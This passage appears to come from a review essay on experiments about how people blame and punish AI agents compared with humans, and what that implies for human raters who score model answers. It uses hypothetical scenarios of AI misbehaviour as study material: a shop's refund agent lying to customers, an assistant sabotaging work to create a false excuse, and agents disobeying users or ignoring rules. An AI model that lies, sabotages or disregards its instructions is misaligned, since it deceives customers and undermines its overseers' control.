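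Zhou, Corbett and colleagues pooled 12 studies of how much responsibility people assign to artificial and human partners for good or bad outcomes (*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, 2025). People assigned about half a standard deviation less responsibility to the artificial partners. The gap was 0.63 standard deviations in the nine studies where people only imagined the interaction. In the three where they actually interacted with a partner, it was 0.19 and could easily have arisen by chance. Three studies are too few to settle the question, and they also took place in laboratories while the others ran online. Still, the smaller gap is a reason to suspect that vignettes exaggerate people's leniency, and that a customer arguing with an agent would be less forgiving than someone reading about the argument.

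At least one set of experiments found that people judged machines neither more leniently nor more harshly than humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) described events that involved both a person and an autonomous machine. Participants blamed whichever of the two had broken a norm, and they blamed a machine as much as a person for doing so. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human standards once they see them as acting on their own. Lima's results don't fit this very well, because there the gap between machines and humans was about as wide when both worked alone as when both had supervisors.

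### Accidents and intentions

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection of comparisons, and it includes cases where people judge machines more harshly. The researchers presented dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, randomly assigning each person to a human or a machine version. They conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical models, judgement of a machine depends mainly on how much harm people see in the act, while judgement of a human depends on harm and intention in combination.

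They also found that people see either a lot of intention in a human act or hardly any, but ascribe a narrow range of intention to machines. As a hypothetical example, suppose an act does 8 units of harm, and people condemn it in proportion to harm times intention. A human who did it by accident, with an intention of 0.1, would get 0.8 units of condemnation, and one who did it on purpose, with an intention of 0.9, would get 7.2. If people always ascribe an intention of about 0.4 to a machine, it would get about 3.2 in both cases. People would therefore condemn the machine more than the human for an accident and less for a deliberate wrong.

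The scenarios broadly follow this pattern. After a crash, people were more forgiving of a human driver than of a self-driving car. They also harshly judged AIs that took a risk and failed. But they judged a human more harshly than a machine for a biased hiring or promotion decision, and gave a human more credit for correcting such a bias. Differences in perceived intention explain most of the leniency towards unfair machines, but not why people object more to machines that cause physical harm. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed the same all-or-nothing view of humans in their written explanations. They either held the person fully responsible or attributed the act to a mistake, while they often described the AI as merely programmed.

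Other studies suggest limits to this principle. Maninger and Shank found that people considered harmful acts *more* wrong when a human committed them. But their harm scenarios were two insults and a dog trainer jabbing a dog, none of which is an accident or a serious injury to a person. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared blame for humans, AIs and corporations whose decisions put others at risk. According to a summary in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), people were less willing to blame the AI after a bad outcome than after a neutral one. If people judged machines only by outcomes, the bad outcome should have increased the blame. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that a bad outcome leads people to look for a human to hold responsible.

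The refund case shows why the distinction between accidents and intentions matters for training. A clerk who misstated the return limit just after looking it up could hardly claim to have made a mistake, so if Hidalgo's pattern holds, people would condemn the clerk more than the agent. If neither had looked up the rule and both got it wrong, raters would probably excuse the clerk as confused but might not excuse the agent. The excess penalty for AI, compared with how people judge a human, would then be larger for honest errors than for lies. This prediction comes from stories about cars and job applications, and the refund lie does no physical harm, so the effect on ratings could be small.

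### Killing one to save four

In a dilemma that Malle and colleagues introduced to this field in 2015, four miners on a runaway train will die unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Participants judged either a repairman or a repair robot facing this choice. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), far fewer people thought it wrong for the robot to divert the train than for the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. People seemed to expect a machine to sacrifice one person to save four, and to blame it if it didn't.

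This finding has not replicated well. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and the original questions, and found only a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction. They found a stronger effect after adding a family tie between whoever pulled the lever and the person on the track.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are the clearest case of people blaming an AI more. In the first, 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted a trolley or let it run on. Average blame was 44 out of 100 for the AI and 32 for the worker, and the gap hardly depended on whether the trolley was diverted. But the students did not consider the AI's choice significantly more wrong or less permissible than the worker's. In the second experiment, the only way to save five people was to push someone off a footbridge, and participants blamed the AI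 and the human equally.

In a third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. The paper presents the results as confirming the first two experiments, but for blame they do so only weakly, as the overall gap shrank from 12 points to fewer than 4. The difference in permissibility did hold up, with students rating the AI's conduct at 50 points and the human's at 59. In the trolley case, the AI's blame averaged 44 whether it acted or not, while the human's averaged 48 for acting and 34 for doing nothing. These averages resemble Malle's earlier result, in which the AI was blamed more than the human for inaction, but the difference between acting and doing nothing did not depend significantly on who was judged.

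### When people remember the engineers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, repeated the mine-train dilemma with 1,002 American adults and added conditions about the robot's engineers. One group judged a repairman, and another judged a state-of-the-art repair robot. A third group judged the same robot but was told that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

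The same share of people, 71.1 percent, called diverting the train permissible for the repairman and for the robot. There is no sign of a double standard, although with about 250 people in each group, the study could have missed a true difference of up to eight points. A smaller share called it permissible for the robot that engineers had programmed (61.8 percent) and for the engineers themselves (62.9 percent).

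Participants must already have known that people had programmed the first robot, but mentioning the engineers was enough to make them judge an identical act more strictly than when a human did it. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter rules because programmers decide in advance, with time to think, whereas a repairman has to choose on the spot. The evidence for the stricter judgement is moderate (p = 0.027 for the programmed robot against the repairman). It is weaker on whether the train *should* be diverted, where 73.1 percent agreed for the repairman and 68.3 percent for the programmed robot, a gap that may be chance.

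Considering the developer's role doesn't seem to reduce the responsibility people assign to the AI either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged who had caused a harmful outcome to which a human and an AI had both contributed. They saw the AI as the greater cause when it had chosen the means, or both the goal and the means, and the human as the greater cause when the human had chosen everything. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently judged the human more causal than the AI, even for the same action. Participants also judged the developer highly causal, which lowered the human user's share but not the AI's.

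Raters know that the text they are judging comes from a company's model, and the company is paying them to help shape it. If the effect in the mine-train study extends to ordinary lapses, they may be stricter than a member of the public who simply encounters a chatbot. But Chen and Xie asked whether a tragic choice was allowed, not how bad a reply was after the fact, so their study is weak evidence about how raters judge ordinary lapses.

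### An AI with a name and a dog

People blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as a university algorithm that prioritized high-status people for Covid vaccines. One group read about the AI only as a program. The other read that it was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old male who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. Average blame for the AI on a seven-point scale was 2.36 in the first group and 3.03 in the second. Both groups gave the programmers and the company at least 5.6.

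In another experiment, 101 participants read a story in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and divided the responsibility between the AI and several humans. The AI received 5.8 percent when it was described as just an algorithm, and 10.2 percent when it was described as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and played the guitar. This difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), so most of the evidence comes from the vaccine and censorship stories.

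Joo's scenarios show what raises blame for an AI, but they can't show whether an AI is blamed more than a person would be, because no human commits the same act in them. Even the AI described as having hobbies received far less blame than the humans involved. Still, the result suggests that a company that gives its refund agent a name and a cheerful personality should expect somewhat harsher reactions when the agent lies.

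### Betrayal and disobedience

People are especially lenient when an AI defies authority. In one of Maninger and Shank's subversion scenarios, a robot turns its back while its user questions its work. Thirty-nine percent of participants saw nothing morally wrong in the AIs' acts of subversion, compared with 18 percent for the same acts by humans. On the five-point scale, the average wrongness rating was 2.66 for AIs and 3.11 for humans. Participants apparently didn't think of a machine as having a place in a hierarchy that it could reject.

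The results for betrayal depend on the measure. In the experiment with closely matched scenarios, people judged betrayal by AIs and by humans about equally wrong. But after Maninger and Shank adjusted for perceived ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness, people blamed AIs less for betrayal and more for unfairness. The unfairness result is in a sense evidence of over-penalising, because an AI gets more blame than a human whom people see as equally able and as acting with equal intention. But people rarely see an AI that way, and without the adjustment they blamed AIs less than humans.

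In *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics* (2024), He, Gu and colleagues found that 40 students in Shenzhen judged betrayal and subversion slightly less harshly when the offender was an AI. On a scale from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral), betrayal averaged 1.50 for humans and 1.64 for AIs. For subversion, the paper reports 1.68 and 1.78, although its overall average implies that the AI figure should be about 1.88. The students considered all of these acts quite immoral. An early electrical brain response, which He and colleagues link to a first moral intuition, was also weaker when the offender was an AI.

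An agent that ignores its instructions is a serious problem for a developer, but raters who follow their intuitions may object to it less than they would to a disobedient employee. If people's leniency towards robots that turn their backs extends to models that ignore a system's rules, raters would probably penalise those models too little.

### What people carry over to the next case

An encounter with a misbehaving AI can also change how people treat others afterwards. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments with 2,425 people in total. Participants first received an unfair share of money or work from either an AI or a human. In a second, unrelated game, they could give something up to punish a different human player who had behaved selfishly.

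In the first experiment, 11.7 percent of participants treated unfairly by an AI chose to punish, compared with 18.7 percent of those treated unfairly by a human. The later experiments added a fair player to the second game. Punishment was far more common in them, perhaps for that reason, but the gap remained. In the final experiment, where the choices in the second game had real consequences for 1,004 participants, the rates were 64 percent for an AI and 77 percent for a human. The gap was about ten points in each of two other experiments, one a year before the release of ChatGPT and one a year after, so growing familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to remove it.

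Zhang, Kyung and colleagues attribute the effect to blame. People blamed the AI less than a human for the unfair share, which left them with less desire to punish injustice when they met it again. The researchers call this indifference, but the comparison would look the same if unfair treatment by a human made people more eager to punish and unfair treatment by an AI changed nothing.

The other spillover does work against AI. In Manoli and colleagues' experiments, an assistant at work deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers get into trouble for the delay. In a neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

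In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the misconduct damaged the reputation of the whole group whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. Expected immorality rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants in general, but the difference between the increases was not significant. The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. One AI's sabotage raised the expected immorality of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, but one human's sabotage barely changed the figure for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15.

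The double standard in the paper's title is that people changed their minds about AIs more than about humans. Even after reading about the sabotage, though, they expected less immorality from AIs in general than from people in general. Manoli and colleagues think opinions of AIs shifted more because people see AIs as all much alike and so take one case as strong evidence about the rest, whereas they already know that humans vary widely in how morally they behave.

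Participants also thought worse of the human saboteur than of the artificial one. The averages were 5.30 for the human and 4.53 for the chatbot in the first experiment, and 5.58 and 5.17 in the second. The paper describes the chatbot as more harshly judged in the first experiment, which contradicts the averages it reports.

A rater who has just read the refund lie might, by the same mechanism, expect the worst of the next agent too. If the rater is comparing two AI answers, general distrust lowers the ratings of both and leaves the choice between them mostly unchanged. If the rater is scoring one answer at a time from 1 to 7, the distrust could lower an honest agent's score by a point because of something another agent did. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions of groups, not scores for later answers, so the size of this effect can't be estimated from their results.

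### Against the human baseline

The table lists the direct comparisons between an AI and a human who did the same thing. Where two numbers appear, the AI's comes first.

| Study | Act | Measure | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Harmful offence in medicine or war | Responsibility, 0 to 3 | AI lower, 1.48 and 2.34 |
| Lima and colleagues | The same | Wish to punish, 0 to 3 | AI lower, 1.42 and 2.41 |
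| Wilson and colleagues | Wrongs from real encounters | Wrongness and blame | AI lower on both |
| Maninger and Shank | 18 violations of six kinds | Wrongness, 1 to 5 | AI slightly lower, 3.41 and 3.56 |
| Maninger and Shank | The same | Blame, 1 to 5 | AI much lower, 2.34 and 3.88 |
| He and colleagues | Betrayal | Morality, 1 (worst) to 5 | AI judged slightly less immoral, 1.64 and 1.50 |
| Manoli and colleagues | Sabotage at work | Expected immorality, 1 to 7 | AI lower, 4.53 and 5.30, then 5.17 and 5.58 |
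| Hidalgo and colleagues | Unfair decisions | Moral judgement | AI judged less harshly |
| Hidalgo and colleagues | Accidents and physical harm | Moral judgement | AI judged more harshly |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Trolley dilemma, first experiment | Blame, 0 to 100 | AI higher, 44 and 32 |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Footbridge dilemma, second experiment | Blame, 0 to 100 | No detectable difference |
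| Chen and Xie | Diverting a mine train | Share who call it permissible | Equal, 71.1 percent each |
| Chen and Xie | The same, engineers mentioned | Share who call it permissible | AI judged more strictly, 61.8 and 71.1 percent |

For most wrongs, people blame an AI less than a person, and they consider its act about as wrong or slightly less so. There is some evidence that they judge AI more harshly for accidents that injure people, in one version of the trolley dilemma, and when they have just thought of the machine's designers. None of these cases resembles the refund lie. The closest match in the table is the sabotage story, in which the assistant also acts on purpose and sets up a false excuse, and people thought worse of the human in that case.

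That leaves open whether raters are too harsh by the other two baselines, the rating guidelines and the harm done.

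## Why punish a machine, and who is punished in its place?

People usually want to punish a machine less than a person for the same wrong, but many still want to punish it, and it isn't obvious what they hope to achieve. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, participants rated how aware the offender was of what it had done. Machines averaged 0.54 on a four-point scale, and humans averaged 1.92. If the aim is to make the offender suffer, there seems little point in punishing a machine that people think is barely aware of what it did.

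### Five possible motives

Someone might want to punish the shop's refund agent to get retribution, deter or correct misconduct, express a norm, or relieve anger. If the agent can't suffer, these motives lead to different predictions.

Retribution means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. People with this motive should lose interest in punishing a target that can't suffer, or feel dissatisfied afterward. They should also be harsher on a machine that seems to have feelings.

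Deterrence means discouraging future wrongs through the threat of a penalty. The target has to take the penalty into account but doesn't have to suffer, so an agent that counts a fine as a cost may avoid it without feeling anything. *‘Hard AI Crime’* therefore proposes sanctions as disincentives for AI agents that calculate which action has the best outcome. A penalty could also deter people, such as other shop owners considering a similar agent.

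Correction aims to change how the offender behaves. People who punish for this reason should be more willing to punish a machine if they believe it can learn from punishment, and should see no point in a penalty larger than the machine needs in order to learn.

Punishment can also express a norm by showing everyone who sees it that lying to customers is unacceptable. This doesn't depend on what the target feels, so if there is an audience, punishing an AI agent makes about as much sense as punishing a clerk. People may also punish to relieve anger, which doesn't require an audience. If anger is the motive, angrier people should punish more, perhaps even when they know punishment is useless.

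### Punishing without expecting much from it

Before reading the story, Lima's participants doubted that punishing a machine would serve as retribution or deterrence (averages of −0.89 and −0.75 on a five-point scale centered on zero). A few minutes later, after reading it, most still wanted some punishment. They also opposed giving machines property (−0.96) or physical independence (−0.55), without which a court would have little to take away.

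Participants believed in only one purpose of punishment, correction, since they tended to agree that machines can learn from their wrongs (0.55). Lima and colleagues suggest that this belief may be the crucial part of the wish to punish, but participants who held it more strongly did not want more punishment (r = −0.02). Perhaps they thought reprogramming would be enough. Participants who more strongly expected punishment to deter the machine (r = 0.34) or serve as retribution (r = 0.28) wanted more of it, but each belief accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

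Anger may explain some of the rest. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot admit that it had faced the mine-train dilemma and had not diverted the train, so four miners died instead of one. In one version it reported this flatly, and in the other it looked down and said it felt guilty and ashamed. Online, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched videos of the robot, and another 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone with it in a laboratory.

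The online participants were only slightly willing to punish the robot. On a scale from 1 (none) to 7, average punishment for the miners' deaths was 2.64 in the American study and 2.18 in the Dutch one. Average blame was higher in both, at 3.13 and 2.59, despite the paper's title. The title refers to the main statistical models, in which people's views of the robot's mind helped predict punishment but not blame.

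In the laboratory, these views predicted neither, and Lee and colleagues conclude that people there were unwilling to punish the robot. This doesn't follow, because views can fail to predict ratings whether the ratings are high or low, and the paper gives no average punishment for the laboratory. Participants whose anger rose during the session wanted more punishment (r = 0.35), so at least some must have chosen more than the minimum. The correlation with disgust was similar (r = 0.40). The correlation with anger fits the idea that people punish machines to relieve anger, but it can't show that anger caused the wish to punish.

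Lee's results are ambiguous about retribution. In an exploratory analysis of the American data, people who saw more capacity for feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more, as we would expect if they wanted retribution. But Lee and colleagues argue, mainly from a complicated pattern in the Dutch data, that people punish a robot because it seems to lack feelings.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants punished the computer by giving up part of their own reward so that it would get less, although they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Someone who believes that punishing a machine is useless may still do it when annoyed, and pressing a thumbs-down button takes less than a second.

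None of these studies properly tests whether people punish to express norms, because none varied only whether other people would see the punishment. Lee's laboratory participants were less anonymous than the online ones, but they also had a real robot in front of them.

### Does it feel like justice?

Punishing a machine seems less satisfying than punishing a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam first confirmed that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. In their next study, people felt a weaker sense of justice after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies replicated only some of the findings, so the difference is probably real but not consistent.

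Eng and Yam considered two explanations. People may punish wrongdoers to tell them something or to make them suffer, and a machine is a poor target for both. Research on revenge between humans makes the first plausible. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) cites a study in which revenge satisfied people when the offender suffered and also recognised why. It also cites evidence that revenge can make people feel worse by keeping them thinking about the offence.

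If people punished a machine only to correct it, they would have no obvious reason to feel cheated. Their lack of satisfaction suggests that they want something from punishment that a machine can't give them, even if they told Lima that they didn't expect it.

### Is it senseless to punish a machine?

Mulligan, a law professor, argues that punishing robots could be reasonable because it can help the victim. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, a charity pays all the costs, and the driver walks away without another thought. The pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel frustrated. Mulligan says the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, which means regaining the standing that the wrong took away. Revenge can provide satisfaction, and so can a public judgement or a sincere apology.

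Mulligan then imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers can't explain it. The manufacturer can pay for the glass, but Mulligan argues that the robot is the immediate cause of the damage and that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing somebody else. Mulligan suggests reviving a medieval practice by handing the robot over to the victim to use or destroy.

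One objection to punishing a robot is that it isn't morally to blame. Mulligan replies that nobody has a settled account of the free will that blame is supposed to require. If free will only means doing what one intended without being forced, an autonomous robot has nearly as much of it as a human. But if a robot is more like a rock, it deserves neither good nor bad treatment, so its moral status gives no reason to spare it.

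This reply removes an objection to punishing robots but isn't a reason to punish them. The reason has to be the benefit to victims, and Mulligan's case explicitly depends on that benefit being real. Eng and Yam's results suggest that victims benefit less from punishing a robot than from punishing a person. The argument also fits the refund agent less well than the gardener. A customer has no single object to take home and smash, and the agent may tell the same lie to thousands of customers, which suggests that the lie comes from how somebody built or instructed it.

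Critics deny that there is anything to punish. Ungless and colleagues quote the philosopher Goetze, who holds that AI has no sensitivity to moral reasoning and that blaming it is "merely shouting into the void". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* sets out a related argument that Robert Sparrow made about military robots in 2007. Sparrow holds that punishment requires suffering that would trouble us if the target turned out to be innocent, so a robot that can't suffer in this way can't be punished. If a robot can suffer in this way, it has a claim to our concern, and sending it to war in place of a soldier only puts a different victim at risk.

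The Gradient's essay argues that punishment may work without suffering. One reason for punishing humans is that the pain of guilt leads them to act differently. A future robot could have a painless state with the same function, in which it registers that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and changes its behaviour accordingly. Treating such a robot as we treat human offenders would then achieve much of what makes punishing humans worthwhile. The essay concedes that this might not strictly count as punishment, and that engineers could build the robot to correct itself as soon as somebody told it about the mistake. If telling the robot works equally well, there is little reason to punish it in order to correct it.

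The disagreement is mostly about what punishment is for. Shouting at something that understands nothing is pointless as a moral conversation, but it may still change a machine built to respond to it, or comfort the person who shouts. Experiments can test whether it does either.

Ungless and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what the public expects. They argue that these expectations depend on how an AI appears to people, regardless of what it really is. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes the AI or a human in its place, but victims feel that the punishment wasn't enough. For instance, it is unclear whether people would regard deleting an AI as a punishment, since earlier research found that they don't see being switched off as inherently harmful to an AI. It is also unclear which copy should be accused when the same software runs in many places.

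### Punishing the people around the machine

If punishing a machine doesn't satisfy people, they may look for another target. John Danaher described this danger in 2016 as part of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but find nobody who deserves it. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports that people there then attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with her death.

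The company behind the machine is a more natural target. Lima's participants also wanted to punish the people and organisations around the machine, such as its manufacturer and its supervisor, all to a similar degree. When the machine worked alone, they wanted harsher punishment for it and for everyone around it except the supervisor. Blaming a machine more therefore doesn't seem to mean blaming others less, and a manufacturer can't count on escaping blame by making the machine more independent. It may not escape legal responsibility either. Ungless and colleagues mention a civil case in which Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for that of its website.

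People can also lose money for using AI. In the experiment by Niszczota and Gruetzner, workers counted emojis in five pictures, and some could look up a correct answer from an LLM. Another 491 people in the United Kingdom then each received 40 tokens, which they could spend to destroy part of the 100-token bonus of a worker with a perfect score. Each token spent destroyed five. On average, participants destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of workers who had used the LLM for every picture and about 10 percent for those who had no access to it. The share destroyed rose with each extra use of the LLM.

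Participants destroyed slightly more of the bonus when workers themselves reported no use (11.5 percent) than when the record showed none (9.7 percent), apparently because they were a little suspicious of the workers' word.

The LLM's answers were all correct, so it had done nothing wrong. Niszczota and Gruetzner think that participants were punishing the user's character, because those who destroyed more also tended to rate heavy users as lazier. But participants may have given low ratings partly to justify what they had just done. The experiment also had no workers who got their answers from another person, so it can't show whether participants objected to the AI or would have punished any shortcut.

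*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) compared advice from AI with advice from people. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person recommending either the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the decisions and could spend up to 20 points on punishment, where each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

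They spent an average of 5.4 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, and 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice, whether from the AI or a human. Selfish advice was therefore a partial excuse, and about as good a one from the AI as from a human. The data fit poorly with a difference of more than about a third of a point between the two. If the person had ignored generous advice, the average was higher, at 6.0 points when the AI had written it and 6.2 when a human had, a difference that could easily be chance.

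When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser (36 percent of the total) than to a human one (38 percent). This gap may be too small to affect punishment. Participants may also have ignored the adviser when they punished, because they could take points only from the decision-maker.

Handing over the whole task may offer more protection than asking for advice. In Feier's laboratory experiment, 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if another participant received a bonus. The delegate was another person for some and an algorithm for others. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units.

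When an answer was wrong and cost the other participant the bonus, people who had relied on their own work received 8.5 units on average, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 13.0 (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made little difference: those who did so received 8.3 units, compared with 7.3 for those who relied on their own work. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment and warn that companies might exploit this.

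That conclusion goes further than the data. All four averages are rewards, so after a failure, delegating to a machine earned people a larger reward on average rather than sparing them a loss. The paper also doesn't test whether the benefit of delegating was larger with a machine than with a person. A rough calculation from its averages and p-values suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The failure was a wrong answer to a puzzle, not a moral lapse.

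The three experiments put people in different positions, so they don't really contradict each other. Niszczota's workers gained from a shortcut, Leib's decision-makers chose to be selfish themselves, and Feier's delegators left the work to a machine that was as good as they were. In all three, participants could punish only the person, by taking money, so the results can't show that punishment moved from the machine to the person. They show how people treat a human who used a machine when they can't punish the machine.

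### A low score lands on the answer

Rating a model's answers reverses the setup of the experiments, where only the person could lose anything. A rater can take points only from the answer, so one who is angry with the shop or the developer can express that anger only by giving the answer a lower score, unless the form asks who was at fault.

Suppose a rater thinks the refund lie deserves a 3, but is annoyed that the shop let an untested agent talk to customers, so takes off two points and enters a 1. Only the 1 reaches the reward model. The agent has been over-penalised by two points compared with a clerk who got a 3 for the same lie. Those two points were a judgement of the shop, so they don't show that this rater judges AI more harshly than people. A different rater might have punished the shop through the clerk's score too, for training the clerk badly, and the comparison would then show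 no difference.

The same thing can happen to an honest answer. A customer asks about a jacket on day 35, and the agent correctly and politely says that the 30-day limit has passed. The customer thinks the limit is mean and presses thumbs down, so a complaint about the shop's rule becomes a bad rating for a true answer.

Lima's results suggest that such mixed motives could be common, since people wanted to punish the manufacturer and the supervisor as well as the machine. But nobody in that survey was rating answers, so we can only guess how often raters mean to punish the company. Ungless and colleagues suggest that giving people a structured way to express ridicule and other informal sanctions could improve training data. Even without one, a developer who reads the complaints may notice that the return policy is the problem and tell the shop, whereas the training procedure can only change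 the model.

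## Do people who rate or train an AI act like punishers?

People become somewhat harsher when they know that an AI will learn from their choices, at least in the ultimatum game. It is less certain whether paid raters also become harsher when a model lies. Few studies have directly measured how severely raters mark down moral lapses, so the closest evidence comes from studies in which people bargained over a few cents, voted for violinists or trained virtual dogs.

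### The rater's job and the punisher's

The rater who scores the refund lie resembles the observer in a third-party punishment game because neither has lost anything, but their situations otherwise differ a good deal. The last column of the table is a guess based on experiments with punishers.

| Feature | Observer in a game | Rater at work | Likely effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal cost | Pays for every point taken | Pays nothing for a low score | Harsher |
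| Loss to the wrongdoer | Loses money | Has no money to lose | Milder |
| Being the victim | No | No | Milder than a customer |
| Anger | One fresh offence | Many offences in a row, all on a screen | Unclear |
| Anonymity | Usually complete | The employer can check the scores | Closer to what the employer expects |
| Guidelines | None | Usually written | Closer to the guidelines, even harsh ones |
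| Pay | Depends on the decision | The same for any careful score | Less reason to hold back |
| Decision | Sanction one person | Often choose between two answers | Depends on the other answer |

The best reason to expect low scores is that raters don't have to pay to give them. In *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2023), about 30 people could punish someone who had divided money unfairly with a stranger. The average punishment was 6.15 when they had to pay for it and 8.32 when it was free, about a third more (p = 0.021). The sample was small, but Egas and Riedl also found that punishment depends strongly on its cost relative to its impact, according to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*. Although a rater can give a low score for free, one score among thousands has almost no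 impact.

A rater can't take anything from the agent, though, and Buskens and colleagues found that people rejected far fewer unfair offers when rejection took nothing from the proposer. But a low score can send a message. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the desire to make a wrongdoer lose something from the desire to send him a message. In their experiment, 111 men could pay to punish a player who had kept money entrusted to him. In some rounds the wrongdoer would receive a letter about the punishment, and in others he would lose money without learning why. The men punished in both cases, but more often and more heavily when the wrongdoer would find out.

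Afterwards, the punishers rated the importance of deterrence at 3.06 out of 5 on average, and retribution at 1.75. Yet many had paid for hidden punishment, which can't deter anyone. A rater who says a very low score is meant to teach the model may also have other motives.

The same experiment supports the idea that raters would punish more mildly than customers. Participants punished less often and spent less when someone else was the victim, even though each version involved three people. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of punishment online, says the opposite, that people are most punitive as bystanders. Crockett's comparison is more convincing because the two versions were so similar, and it agrees with the older games.

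The question on the form might make raters stricter again. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were. On average, 79 percent of them gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and for about a quarter the gap was more than half a point. They may have thought other people were more vulnerable. But a rater who has to imagine every customer who might read the refund lie could still score it lower than one who considers only their own reaction.

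### Anger, pay and written rules

*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that people punish more when an experiment makes them angry. It also reports two new experiments on whether people punish less if they can express their feelings in another way. In total, 1,884 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners who sometimes exploited them. Participants who could tell the partner how they felt punished exploitation slightly less. Those who recorded their feelings privately punished it just as much, and in the larger experiment they also became slightly more inclined to punish partners regardless of how the partners behaved.

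A comment box next to the score might therefore help a little if raters believe somebody reads it, but otherwise it might do nothing or even some harm. However, the effects in the games were very small, and the participants thought they were writing to a person.

Raters may also carry emotions from one item to the next. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites experiments in which sadness or disgust with an unrelated cause made people reject more unfair offers. A rater who has just read a violent conversation could be harsher on the refund agent for the same reason. But someone who reads such material every day might get used to it, and it's hard to predict the effect of months of work from a few minutes of disgust in a laboratory. People who had been treated unfairly by an AI were less willing to punish a human in the next game, so a bad experience doesn't always make the next judgement harsher.

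Anonymity removes reputation as a motive for punishing, but other motives remain. Ma, Li and colleagues argue in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012) that emotion can lead people to reject unfair offers even when their reputation is not at stake. Raters also aren't fully anonymous, since the employer can drop people whose work looks careless. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), for example, each participant who rated toxicity or sentiment scored 50 sentences plus two attention checks, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed the checks or finished too quickly. Such screening gives raters a reason to be careful but no obvious reason to be severe.

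Guidelines can reduce the influence of personal feelings, but they leave plenty to judgement. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four experienced annotators scored safety and helpfulness separately. A safety score of 2 meant moderate problems, and a 1 meant significant concerns that could cause harm. These definitions don't make clear which score a lie about a 60-dollar jacket should get. The paper also describes the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another, so it's unclear how low a strict annotator could go. Separate scales do let the developer, rather than each rater, decide how much a lapse should count against a helpful answer.

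Guidelines might also change what raters think is wrong, not only what they write down. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* reports that people can learn from another person's preferences a standard for rejecting unfair offers.

### Voting against the better performer

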